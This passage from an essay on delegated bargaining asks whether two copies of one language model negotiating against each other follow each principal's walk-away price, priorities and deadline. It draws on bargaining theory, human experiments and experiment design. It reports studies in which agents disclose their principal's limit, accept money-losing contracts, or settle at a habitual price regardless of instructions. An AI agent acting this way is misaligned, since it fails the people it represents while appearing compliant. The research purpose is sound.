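# Whether deals between two copies of one AI model follow each side's walk-away price, priorities and deadline

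## What does it mean for a deal to respond to each side's instructions?

In delegated bargaining, a person or firm with something at stake, called the principal, has someone else, called the agent, negotiate for them. House sellers have long used estate agents, and litigants have used lawyers. The agent can now be a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It reads its principal's instructions, trades messages and offers with the other side, and closes the deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart negotiates small contracts with thousands of suppliers through agents from the firm Pactum, and that a system called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu.

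If two principals each delegate to a copy of the same model, the model bargains with itself, which researchers call self-play. One copy is the buyer and the other the seller, and they differ only in their roles and in what their principals have told them. If one principal's situation changes and she tells her agent, the deal might change to match. Or the copies might settle on the model's default, the deal it usually reaches regardless of what the principals tell it.

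### The terms of a bargain

Each principal has a worst price at which a deal still beats no deal. This is the walk-away price, which economists call the reservation price: a minimum *s* for the seller and a maximum *b* for the buyer. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, build a bargaining game on these two numbers and hide each from the other side. When *b* is at least as large as *s*, any price between them leaves neither party worse off than walking away. That interval is the bargaining range, or "zone of possible agreement" in the negotiation literature, and its width *b* − *s* is the surplus, the total gain that the two sides have to divide. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*, so the seller's surplus share is

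k = (p − s) / (b − s).

A share of 0 means that the seller got only her minimum, and a share of 1 means that the buyer paid his maximum.

Walk-away prices often come from what a principal could get elsewhere. The best such outside option is usually called the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses, defines it as the payoff a party can secure if the talks fail. For example, a seller whose neighbour has firmly offered $55 has no reason to take $50 from a stranger.

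A deadline ends the talks at a fixed point, while impatience makes a deal worth less to a side with each round of delay before then. Impatience is usually expressed as a patience parameter between 0 and 1, which multiplies the side's gain once for each further round of talks. At 0.9, a gain of $30 is worth $27 if it comes one round later.

When a deal has several terms, each side also has priorities among them. The job offers in *PieArena* cover salary, bonus, start date, location and assignment. If a candidate cares most about location and a recruiter cares most about salary, the candidate can accept a lower salary in exchange for the location they want, and both benefit.

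The walk-away price, priorities and deadline in an agent's instructions need not match the principal's real ones. Liang and Xu note that a firm has a real cost of delay but can choose any patience parameter for its agent's prompt. The agent can respond only to that parameter. Some of a person's preferences can also be lost before they reach the prompt. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a book exchange, agents briefed by a five-minute chat ranked books the way their person did on 61% of pairs. A deal can therefore follow the instructions closely and still miss what the principal wanted.

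### A bicycle for sale

If a seller will accept no less than $40 for her bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $100, the bargaining range is $60 wide. An equal split puts the price at $70, where each side gains $30.

Now the seller's minimum rises to $60, perhaps because a friend has offered her that much. Nothing else changes. The range has shrunk to $40, an equal split gives each side $20, and the price becomes $80. It has risen by $10 for a $20 rise in the seller's minimum, or 50 cents on the dollar. That ratio is the responsiveness slope: the change in the agreed price per dollar of change in one side's walk-away price, with all else held fixed. (An equal split is only the simplest prediction, and other theories of bargaining give other slopes.)

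A second pair of agents might sell used bicycles for about $70 whatever the principals say. Before the seller's minimum rose, nobody could have told the two pairs apart. Afterwards, the second pair still settles at $70, which is above the seller's new minimum of $60 and below the buyer's maximum of $100. The seller's agent has kept to the new minimum but hasn't used it to get a higher price. The seller now gains $10 instead of $30, and her share of the surplus has fallen from one half to one quarter.

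| Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Price at an equal split | Seller's share if the price stays at $70 | Does $70 respect both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $100 | $70 | 0.50 | Yes |
| $60 | $100 | $80 | 0.25 | Yes |
| $40 | $80 | $60 | 0.75 | Yes |
| $80 | $100 | $90 | None (a $10 loss) | No |

Someone who checked only for broken limits would find no problem until the last row. But the same habit is present in every row, and in the third it hurts the buyer, because his tighter budget did not get him a better deal.

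Bergemann and colleagues also treat respecting the limit as a necessary condition, and surplus as what the agent should maximise once it has met that condition. In their tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, which included each model against itself, agents broke their own limits less than 1% of the time when a mutually acceptable price existed. When no such price existed and the right response was to walk away, seller agents accepted a losing price in 0% to 2.3% of cases, depending on the model. Weaker models can do much worse. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the least capable group accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, against 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. We can therefore expect a strong model to stay within its limits almost always, but knowing that it did tells us almost nothing about where the price fell within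 the acceptable range.

An agent can obey its principal's limit and still win the principal nothing beyond it. The clearest example is a test in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which scores agents on duties taken from the law of agency. Liu counts a breach of loyalty only when the agent agrees to something worse than the principal's limit, and reports surplus separately. One simple rule-following agent captured 0.70 of the surplus it could have won. Liu then added a single sentence in which the agent stated its principal's limit. The other side was a script written to exploit such disclosures, and every agreement landed exactly on the limit, which reduced the surplus to zero. The agent still had a perfect loyalty score, although Liu's separate confidentiality check does catch the added sentence.

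Language models produce a similar pattern even when no one plants the sentence. In the marketplace half of Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, buyer agents closed nearly every deal but captured almost none of the available surplus. The seller was always Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so only one of the four buyers negotiated with a copy of its own model, and those two copies ran at different levels of reasoning effort.

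These buyers also show that an agent can respond to its instructions and still get a bad result. If a buyer's agent always pays the buyer's maximum, the price changes dollar for dollar with that maximum but doesn't change with the seller's minimum. Judging a pair of agents therefore requires the slope for each side and the surplus share.

A seller's walk-away price can still matter when similar used bicycles go for $70. If she could count on getting $70 from the next customer, her walk-away price would be $70, not $40 or $60. A lower minimum means that she cannot count on the going rate, so her own alternatives are part of what the two sides are bargaining over. It is fair to object that $70 seems a reasonable price, since a shop would charge it without asking about anybody's private limits. This objection has more force where principals state limits carelessly or exaggerate them, because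 an agent that follows every stated number rewards the exaggeration.

### One model on both sides

When two different models bargain, the price reflects differences in their habits and skills as well as their instructions. Liang and Xu paired the strongest models of different companies and found that reversing which company's model did the selling shifted the division of surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. Self-play removes the differences between models but leaves the effects of role, speaking order, instructions and chance, so it is a good setting for studying the effect of instructions.

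Using two copies of one model also makes a habit harder to notice. Both agents have the same tendencies, so if the model leans towards some settlement, neither side pushes against it. Suppose that the seller's copy tends to open at $90 for a used bicycle, that the buyer's copy tends to open at $50, and that both are inclined to meet halfway. They agree on $70 after a seemingly sensible negotiation, but the price would have been the same whether the seller's minimum was $40 or $60. The midpoint between the offers responds to each side's limit only if the offers themselves do. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace for employees' belongings, two agents running on the same Claude model did meet halfway, selling a folding bicycle for $65 after an asking price of $75 and an offer of $55. Those three numbers are not enough to tell whether $65 reflected what either owner would have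 accepted.

A model's default can also be a habitual split of the surplus, which, unlike a habitual price, lets the price change with the seller's minimum. In Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations over supply contracts, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The share ranged from 53% to 91% among the Qwen models, so the habit depends on the particular model at least as much as on the company. In the bicycle example, a hypothetical pair that always gave the buyer 70% of the surplus would settle at $58 when the seller's minimum was $40 and at $72 when it was $60. A seller might resent that strong default, but the deal responds to her instructions more than one from the pair stuck at $70, which looks fairer in the first sale but ignores her minimum.

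The two copies have the same trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, but each has its own instructions. In the experiments of Bergemann and colleagues, every agent receives its own limit in its instructions and reasons in a block of text that the other side cannot read. Zhu and colleagues likewise keep each side's preferences and outside option private. The shared weights give both copies the same general information about bicycle prices and haggling, but the $60 figure in the seller's instructions can reach the buyer's copy only through what the seller's copy writes and how it bids.

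A copy sometimes tells the other side its principal's limit. Liu tested 17 models against a scripted opponent, not against themselves, and they disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. In any experiment, it therefore matters a good deal which limits each agent knew. Two agents that can see both limits can calculate a price from them using a norm of fairness, but two agents with private limits have to convey the strength of their positions by bargaining. A price that changes with the limits when both agents can see them may not change when they are private.

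### The deal the principal never sees

The seller with the $60 minimum learns that her bicycle has sold for $70. The price is above her limit, so she has no obvious reason to complain. But if her agent would also have got $70 had she named $40 instead, her instruction made no difference. She can't tell whether that is the case from a single sale.

This kind of delegation hides the process as well as the alternative. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that people will never see most exchanges between agents, only their outcomes. Outcomes alone are hard to judge. Participants in *Project Deal* rated the deals a weaker model struck for them as almost exactly as fair as those struck by a stronger model, although the weaker model got them worse prices.

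The surplus is $40 whether the bicycle sells for $70 or $80, so the habit only moves $10 of it from her to the buyer. In another sale it might move $10 the other way. These errors could roughly cancel across a whole market, but they would not cancel for a principal who usually has good alternatives. A firm that spends a month finding a second supplier expects better terms from the first one. If its agent settles where the model always settles, the month was wasted, unless the new alternative is so good that the usual price falls outside the firm's limit. Liang and Xu point out that automation lets systematic errors spread across many transactions at once, including supplier relationships too small for a firm to negotiate one by one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises a broader worry, that quirks which are harmless in one agent may compound into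 outcomes that nobody wanted.

Formal mandates would help with only part of this. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how agents should represent people in negotiations. The company has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. A signed mandate could record the $60 minimum, and an agent that sold at $70 would have complied with it. Human agents' duties can go further. Colliander notes that an American stockbroker must look for the best available price.

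Another remedy is to show the principal what deal the agent would have reached under different instructions. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of how people take up AI help in negotiation, suggests interfaces that display counterfactual outcomes, so that users can better judge how far to rely on an agent. Such comparisons are easy to make with two copies of a model. One can rerun the sale from the start with the seller's minimum at $40 instead of $60 and every other word unchanged, and do so often enough to tell a real difference from chance. This would be close to impossible with a human agent, who would remember the first negotiation.

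## How much should the deal move?

When the seller's minimum rose from $40 to $60, an equal split raised the price of the bicycle by $10, or 50 cents for each dollar added to the minimum. Other theories of bargaining give different figures, depending on what each side knows, how patient it is and what sort of alternative it has to a deal. People bargaining over real money usually move less than theory predicts, so it is useful to compare a language model with both theory and human behaviour.

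### When both sides know the limits

Rearranging the definition of the surplus share gives the price as a weighted average of the two limits:

p = s + k(b − s) = (1 − k)s + kb.

If the seller's share of the surplus, *k*, stays fixed, an extra dollar on the buyer's maximum raises the price by *k* dollars, and an extra dollar on the seller's minimum raises it by 1 − *k* dollars. These amounts always add up to $1, so if both limits rise by $10, the price rises by $10, whatever the value of *k*.

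A low slope for one side may therefore just mean a high slope for the other. With the hypothetical pair that always gave the buyer 70% of the surplus, the price rises by 70 cents for each dollar added to the seller's minimum and by only 30 cents for each dollar added to the buyer's maximum. The seller's limit affects the price more because she gets less of the surplus. The price is close to her minimum, so it has to rise when her minimum does.

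The usual argument for *k* = 1/2 comes from John Nash, who in 1950 listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. It should waste nothing and treat identically placed sides alike. It should not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, or change when options that nobody would have chosen are removed. The only settlement that meets all these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For a single price, that product is (p − s)(b − p). Its derivative with respect to *p* is s + b − 2p, which is zero at the midpoint, p = (s + b)/2, so a change in either side's limit moves the price by half as much.

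Economists have proposed several alternatives to Nash's solution, but these give nearly the same answer for a simple division of money. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, note that every well-known solution of this kind gives a slope of one half when neither side minds risk. Giving one side more weight in Nash's formula changes the individual slopes but not their sum, and common forms of risk aversion don't bring the sum below 1 either. So when both sides know both limits, a sum well below 1 is harder to explain than a single slope below one half.

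### When each side knows only its own limit

Private limits change the prediction because each side now has a reason to misstate its position. The standard example comes from Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983). A buyer has value *v* and a seller has cost *c*, and each knows only that the other's value or cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller simultaneously writes down an ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two, and otherwise they don't trade.

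Suppose that the seller follows the rule

ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

Her asks then spread evenly from 1/4 upwards. If the buyer raises his bid slightly, he wins a few more trades, each worth *v* minus his bid. But he also pays half of the increase on every trade he would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to his bid minus 1/4. His best bid balances the two effects:

v − bid = (bid − 1/4)/2, which gives bid = 2v/3 + 1/12.

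The same reasoning from the seller's side leads back to the ask we started with. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two rules form an equilibrium. The price is the average of bid and ask:

p = (v + c)/3 + 1/6.

Each slope is now one third, and they add up to two thirds. The remaining third of the weight falls on the middle of the range that both sides expected beforehand, which is 1/2 and so contributes the constant 1/6. The price is therefore the average of the buyer's value, the seller's cost and that midpoint. Two fully rational bargainers are pulled towards a shared expectation, much as two copies of a model might be pulled towards the usual price of a bicycle.

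Suppose, for example, that each limit could have been anything from $0 to $120. With a minimum of $40 and a maximum of $100, the seller asks for $56.67, the buyer bids $76.67, and they trade at $66.67. If the seller's minimum rises to $60, she asks for $70 and the price rises to $73.33, an increase of $6.67 instead of $10. Her share of the surplus falls from 44% to 33%, although neither side has made a mistake.

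If her minimum rises again, to $80, her ask of $83.33 is above his bid and the sale falls through, though any price from $80 to $100 would have suited both. In this equilibrium the two sides miss every trade whose total gain is below 1/4 of the range, here $30. These missed trades make up 44% of the trades worth making but only 16% of the total gain, because they are the least valuable. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading procedure can avoid such losses entirely under conditions like these, unless an outsider subsidises it or someone is forced to trade at a loss.

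The one-third slope depends on this procedure, this spread of values and this equilibrium, which is one of many in the game. Agents that exchange messages over several rounds can learn about each other, so the limits may affect their prices more strongly or more weakly. Researchers disagree about what to expect from such agents. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra play both sides. They treat the midpoint as the natural price for capable agents even when each knows only its own limit, though they acknowledge that no existing theory fits their exact setting. A slope of one third falls short of their benchmark, but it is what this equilibrium of the Chatterjee–Samuelson game predicts. An experiment's design can also create the shared expectation. In the game of Bergemann and colleagues, both agents see the item's description and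 its past prices, so a pull towards those prices need not come from the model's training.

### What an alternative offer is worth

Suppose a bicycle costs the seller $40 and is worth $100 to the buyer, and both sides know this. The buyer then finds the same bicycle in a shop for $80. Theorists disagree about how much this should change the price the two sides agree on.

On one view, the buyer would never pay more than $80 now that he has the shop, so the two sides split the surplus between $40 and $80 evenly and settle at $60. On the other view, the price stays at $70. Without the shop he would have paid $70 and gained $30, and the shop offers him a gain of only $20, so the seller can ignore his threat to leave. On this view, an outside option affects the price only when it is binding, meaning it beats what the buyer would have got by staying.

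| Shop's price | Price if they split the difference from the shop's offer | Price if only binding options count |
|---|---|---|
| No shop | $70 | $70 |
| $90 | $65 | $70 |
| $80 | $60 | $70 |
| $65 | $52.50 | $65 |
| $50 | $45 | $50 |

Under the first theory, each dollar off the shop's price lowers the agreed price of the bicycle by 50 cents. Under the second, the shop's price has no effect until it falls to $70, and each further dollar off lowers the agreed price by a full dollar. An experiment that tried only shop prices of $90 and $80 would therefore show no response, even if both agents followed the second theory perfectly.

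The disagreement is partly about what ends the talks. If an accident could end them at any moment and send the buyer to the shop, the shop's price affects what both sides risk by holding out, even if the buyer would never choose to go there. It then makes sense to split the difference starting from the shop's offer. If the talks end only when someone walks out, an option that nobody would take should not affect the deal.

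Even in that second case the theory isn't settled. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller with no costs who can sell to either of two buyers, one with a high value *h* and one with a lower value *l*. The principle that only binding options count predicts a price of *h*/2 or *l*, whichever is larger, once everyone is very patient. The seller would get $50 if the buyers' values were $100 and $40, and $70 if they were $100 and $70. Abreu and Manea confirm this for players whose moves ignore the earlier history of the talks. When players can react to that history, the seller can end up with any price from *h*/2 to *h*, and wasteful delays and sales to the wrong buyer also become possible. Language-model agents can normally see the whole conversation, so this wider set of outcomes may be more relevant to them.

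An experimenter's wording can change which prices are defensible, even when the walk-away price stays the same. "Pay no more than $80" and "the bicycle is worth $100 to you, but a shop sells it for $80" both give the buyer a walk-away price of $80. An equal split gives $60 under the first instruction, but $60 and $70 are both defensible under the second.

The choice of theory also affects the scoring. Zhu and colleagues measure each side's gain over its best alternative, so a price of $70 gives the buyer $10 of a $40 surplus, or 25%. If the buyer's gain is instead measured from its value of $100, the same deal is an even split.

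### Patience and deadlines

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model explains how the split might arise. The buyer and seller take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Their patience parameters are *dB* for the buyer and *dS* for the seller, and both sides know all the numbers.

Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the buyer keeps when he makes the offer, and *y* the share that the seller keeps when she does. The buyer has to offer the seller just enough to stop her from waiting a round and making her own proposal, which would be worth *dS* × *y* to her now. So x = 1 − dS·y. For the same reason y = 1 − dB·x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the buyer's share when he moves first:

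x = (1 − dS) / (1 − dB·dS).

Deng and colleagues state the same result with the roles swapped, so that the seller moves first. For the bicycle with limits of $40 and $100, the buyer's opening offer would be as follows.

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | $68.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 15.6% | $90.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 93.8% | $43.75 |

Cutting the buyer's patience parameter from 0.9 to 0.4 costs him more than $22 on a $60 surplus. Yet no time passes in any of these deals, because the other side accepts the first offer. The impatient side settles for less to avoid the delay that refusing would cause.

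Moving first also helps, but much less when both sides are patient. If the seller opened in the first row, the price would be $71.58 instead of $68.42. As both parameters approach 1, the price approaches the midpoint whoever opens, matching the Nash solution.

For any fixed pair of parameters the split is constant, so the slopes on the two limits still add up to 1, but they can be very unequal. In the last row, the price rises by 94 cents for each dollar added to the impatient seller's minimum and by 6 cents for each dollar added to the patient buyer's maximum.

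A fixed deadline works differently because it takes nothing from either side until it arrives, and then both lose the deal. The outcome depends on who makes the last offer. Osborne (2018) shows in the *ECO2030* lecture notes on bargaining that in a single final round, the proposer demands everything and the other side accepts, since refusing would leave it with nothing. If neither side loses anything by waiting until the deadline, whoever proposes last can hold out for that result from the start. The bicycle sells for $100 if the seller makes the final offer and for $40 if the buyer does.

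When the two sides are somewhat impatient, the effect of the last offer fades slowly as the deadline gets further away. Suppose that both parameters are 0.9 and the buyer opens. Working back from the final round gives him 73% of the surplus if the talks can last nine rounds, because he also makes the ninth offer. If they can last ten, the seller makes the final offer and the buyer gets only 34%, although he is just as patient as before.

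This complicates experiments on agents, because almost all of them cap the length of the conversation. The exercises of Zhu and colleagues, for example, stop after six rounds. A cap is a deadline for both sides, whatever the agents are told about how soon either principal needs a deal. It is also hard to say what a deadline for only one principal should do. If the seller can't sell after Friday, the buyer can't buy from her after Friday either. Her deadline weakens her only if he has other bicycles to choose from, or if he gets to make the final offer.

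In practice, people don't seem to treat a deadline as a chance to take everything. Anbarci and Feltovich cite an experiment by Emin Karagözoğlu and Martin Kocher in which some pairs had 90 seconds to bargain and others had ten minutes. The shorter limit affected how often pairs failed to agree and how many deals came at the last moment, but the agreed splits did not differ substantially.

### When the sides care about different things

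A change in priorities may change who gets which part of the deal without changing how the total is divided. Suppose a job candidate and a recruiter are negotiating salary and location, and each spreads 100 points across the two issues. The candidate puts 70 points on location and 30 on salary, and the recruiter does the reverse. Each issue can go entirely to one side or be split in any proportion, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

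If they meet in the middle on both issues, each side gets 50 points. If the candidate gets their preferred location and the recruiter gets their preferred salary, each gets 70. That trade is Nash's solution because no other deal gives a larger product of the two gains.

Now the candidate's circumstances change, and she puts 80 points on salary and 20 on location. The recruiter's priorities don't change. Both now care more about salary than location, but the candidate's preference is stronger, so the trade should reverse. Maximising the product of the gains gives the recruiter the whole of the location issue and moves the salary five sevenths of the way towards the candidate's preferred figure. She gets 57 points and the recruiter gets 50.

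Agents that always met in the middle would have reached the same contract in both cases, with 50 points for each side. That deal looks fair and breaks no limit, but each side loses 20 points in the first case, and the candidate alone loses 7 in the second. A price slope would not show this, so one has to check which issue each side won and how much of the possible joint gain they found. Even trained people miss some of that gain. In a job-offer exercise by Zhu and colleagues, 23 pairs of business students reached 87% of the maximum on average.

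### How far people move

In laboratory studies of bargaining, two people usually divide a sum of money, the "cake", and the experimenter sets each person's disagreement payoff, which is what they get if they fail to agree. We can treat one person as a seller, the other as a buyer, and the seller's share of the cake as the price. The seller's minimum is then her disagreement payoff, and the buyer's maximum is the cake minus his. If the cake is £10 and the disagreement payoffs are £4 for her and £2 for him, the limits are £4 and £8, and an equal split of the surplus gives a price of £6.

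Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, drew each person's disagreement payoff at random every round, from 5% to 45% of the cake, and told both people the amounts. In one version of the game, each person made a single demand, and neither got what they demanded if the two demands together exceeded the cake. In the other, they could exchange offers freely. Theory predicts that in both versions a person's payoff rises by 0.5 for each unit added to their own disagreement payoff. It actually rose by about 0.2 with single demands and 0.3 with free offers. People under-responded even in later rounds, when they had more experience, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference. Standard models of self-interested bargainers could not explain the result, even with risk aversion, but a simple model in which people also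 care about each other's payoffs could.

One likely cause is the appeal of splitting the whole cake in half. In terms of price, that is a fixed default of £5, whatever the limits are. Like the $70 price that the pair of agents always settle on, it breaks no limit as long as neither person could get more than £5 by refusing.

In 2017, Anbarci and Feltovich tested what happens when this default stops being acceptable. They had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn their disagreement payoffs by turning strings of letters into numbers for five minutes, at 15 pence a string. Some got much shorter strings than others, so in about a quarter of the pairs one person earned a disagreement payoff of more than £5 and would have lost money by agreeing to split the £10 evenly. In theory, the two slopes sum to 1. Among pairs that reached a deal, the sums were as follows.

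| | Half the cake acceptable to both | Half the cake would cost one person money |
|---|---|---|
| One demand each | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Two minutes of free offers | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Only the last figure is statistically compatible with a full response. With free offers, 42% of the deals were exact halves when both people could accept half, against 8% when one of them could not. So a default such as an equal split can hide people's response to their bargaining positions over a wide range, then lose most of its influence once one side cannot accept it.

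Other experiments also find partial responses. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied patience, outside options, the risk of breakdown and who moved first, in 32 combinations. The results largely contradicted the exact predictions, but behaviour did shift in the predicted direction. Anbarci and Feltovich calculate that it shifted by 48% to 88% of the predicted amount, depending on the measure. They also describe an earlier study by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, in which people bargained face to face and often split the money equally, even when the favoured person could have had far more by refusing. The social setting seems to matter a great deal, and it may also matter when two polite chatbots bargain.

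The human evidence on outside options is more favourable to theory, or at least to one side of the dispute. In a 1989 test on people, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found that the view that only binding options count predicted the deals better than splitting the difference did. A good outside option can also make a deal harder to reach. In a later game built around one, Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1998) found that people often failed to reach agreements that would have maximised the available surplus.

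We can now compare the different reasons for a weak response. Suppose that bargainers put a weight *w* on some fixed price *m* and the rest on the midpoint of their limits:

p = w·m + (1 − w)(s + b)/2.

Each slope is then (1 − *w*)/2. In the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium *w* is one third, because rational bargainers with private limits rely partly on what they expected beforehand. The value of *w* was also about one third among the Aberdeen pairs who exchanged free offers and could both accept half, although they knew both limits. A model that shifted its deals one third of the way towards $70 for any used bicycle would also produce slopes of one third.

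A slope below one half may therefore reflect an unequal split, private information, an outside option that doesn't bind, or a habit that people have too, so it is not by itself a defect peculiar to language models. A slope near zero on both limits would be harder to excuse, especially when both agents know the limits, since even the least responsive people in these experiments moved by a quarter of the predicted amount. The comparison with people is a little generous to the models, because an agent that accepts half the cake out of fairness gives up its principal's money, while a person gives up her own.

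## How can an experiment separate the principals' influence from the model's habits?

To test a single instruction, an experimenter changes only that instruction, keeps the model, the item, the rules of the talks and the rest of both prompts the same, and starts each run as a fresh conversation. She might run the bicycle sale 100 times with a seller's minimum of $40 and 100 times with $60, then compare the average prices. She needs many runs because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can reach different prices from identical prompts. She then tests the buyer's maximum in the same way, and can do the same for a deadline or a patience parameter.

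### Four versions of one sale

Combining two minimums with two maximums gives four versions of the sale. Suppose one pair of agents always splits the surplus equally, a second always settles at $75, and a third always sells for $10 more than the seller's minimum. They would reach the following prices, with the seller's share of the surplus in brackets.

| Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Equal split | Always $75 | Minimum plus $10 |
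|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $100 | $70 (0.50) | $75 (0.58) | $50 (0.17) |
| $40 | $120 | $80 (0.50) | $75 (0.44) | $50 (0.13) |
| $60 | $100 | $80 (0.50) | $75 (0.38) | $70 (0.25) |
| $60 | $120 | $90 (0.50) | $75 (0.25) | $70 (0.17) |

To summarise results like these, the experimenter can fit the equation

p = a + f·s + g·b,

where *f* is the slope on the seller's minimum, *g* is the slope on the buyer's maximum and *a* is a constant. In this grid, *f* is the average price in the two $60 rows minus the average in the two $40 rows, divided by $20. For the equal split that is ($85 − $75)/$20, or 0.5. The next table adds two behaviours from earlier: a pair that always gives the buyer 70% of the surplus, and a pair whose deals lie one third of the way from the midpoint to $75.

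| Behaviour | Constant *a* | Slope on seller's minimum | Slope on buyer's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always $75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum plus $10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Buyer gets 70% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| One third of the way to $75 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the experimenter changed only the seller's minimum, the pair that sets its price $10 above that minimum would seem to respond perfectly, even though the buyer's maximum has no effect on the price.

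The constant in the last row helps to locate the default, the price towards which the deals lean. The two slopes add up to two thirds, which is one third short of 1, and dividing the constant of 25 by one third gives $75. This calculation doesn't show whether the pull towards $75 comes from a habit or from the shared expectation at work in the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can announce a different range of possible limits while keeping the item the same. The pull should move with the announced range if it comes from rational expectations, but not if it is a habit of selling bicycles for $75.

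The slopes also need error margins. If prices within each version of the sale have a standard deviation of $8, then 15 runs per version give a 95% margin of about 0.20 on each slope, too wide to tell a slope of one half from one third. With 100 runs per version, the margin is about 0.08. Liang and Xu ran each condition 15 times per model, although they had 16 conditions to pool. The lecture notes *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (2015) explain that a slope statistically indistinguishable from zero may mean either that there is no effect or that there are too few data to show one. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how large an effect the data still allow, which is much smaller for an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 than for one from −0.4 to 0.5.

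### When a fixed price looks responsive

Agents with a fixed-price habit will usually still respect their limits. If *d* is the price they tend towards, they will go up to the seller's minimum when *d* is too low for her, and down to the buyer's maximum when *d* is too high for him:

p = min(b, max(s, d)).

Suppose a model habitually settles on $75 when both sides can accept it. If the buyer's maximum is $120 and the seller's minimum is $40, $60, $80 or $100, the prices are $75, $75, $80 and $100. The best-fit line of price against the seller's minimum has a slope of 0.40, which is steeper than the slope of one third in the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium. But in the two sales above $75, the price only matched the seller's minimum, so the seller gained nothing.

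Averaging an all-or-nothing rule can easily produce a moderate slope like this. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) ran auctions in which three GPT-4 agents with private budgets bid for a piece of art. Each extra dollar in a bidder's budget raised the final price by 29 to 35 cents on average. But the price in each auction stayed close to the second-highest budget, so an extra dollar in that budget raised the price by about a dollar, while a small change to either of the other budgets had no effect. The average slopes were about a third of a dollar because each bidder had the second-highest budget about a third of the time. As *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* explains, a statistically significant slope means only that a tilted line fits better than a flat one, not that the relationship is linear.

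It also matters whether the experimenter raises or lowers a limit. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had models negotiate a house sale in self-play, with the seller's minimum fixed at $225,000 and the buyer's maximum at $235,000. For two of the four models, the median price was exactly $225,000. Those models may always concede down to the seller's minimum, or $225,000 may have seemed a natural price for that house, since both agents saw a $240,000 asking price and recent sales of similar homes. Lowering the minimum to $220,000 would distinguish these explanations, because only a model that follows the minimum would then go below $225,000. Raising it to $228,000 would not, because both explanations predict a price of $228,000.

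The experimenter can find the model's usual price in a pilot with very wide limits, then set limits in the main grid that keep this price acceptable to both sides. A few extra versions in which a limit rules out the usual price will show how the deals change. She should also check the average price in every version instead of relying on the fitted line, and count how many deals land exactly on a limit. A cluster of deals at the limits, with an average price that otherwise stays flat as the limits change, indicates the cut-off rule.

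### Price or share of the surplus

Many studies report the surplus share instead of the price, which lets them compare deals over a bag of rice with deals over a car. But the share can easily mislead readers about responsiveness. In the grid above, the equal-splitting pair has the same share in all four versions, while the share of the pair stuck at $75 ranges from 0.25 to 0.58. An analyst who tested whether the instructions affect shares would therefore find an effect only in the unresponsive pair.

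Average shares can mislead even when the limits vary in every trial. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with themselves over ten cheap groceries and drew new limits each time. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal at $2.10 was acceptable to both sides in every trial. A pair that always sold rice for $2.10 would never break a limit, and because the two ranges are equally wide, each side would get half the surplus on average. When both agents knew both limits, the five models did average close to an even split, but that average is compatible with either a fixed price or an equal split in each trial. Equal splitting would give the seller half the surplus every time, while a fixed price would give the seller a share that varied from nothing to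 everything. Fitting the agreed price as a function of the two limits would separate the two explanations directly.

Shares are also noisier when the surplus is small. A random $4 change in the price is 10% of a $40 surplus but 5% of an $80 one. So the price should be the main outcome, with the share reported alongside it to show who gains. If the items differ greatly in value, the experimenter can divide the price and both limits by each item's usual price, which leaves the slopes unchanged.

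### Deals that disappear

A failed sale has no price, so any analysis of prices leaves it out. This can make prices appear to respond to the seller's minimum when the agents are not adjusting their proposals to it. Suppose the agents consider only one price in each negotiation, equally likely to be $65, $75 or $85, and the seller's agent walks away from anything below her minimum. With a minimum of $40, every sale goes through, at an average of $75. With a minimum of $80, two thirds of the sales fail and the rest go through at $85. The average price of completed deals therefore rises by $10 for a $40 increase in the minimum, a slope of 0.25.

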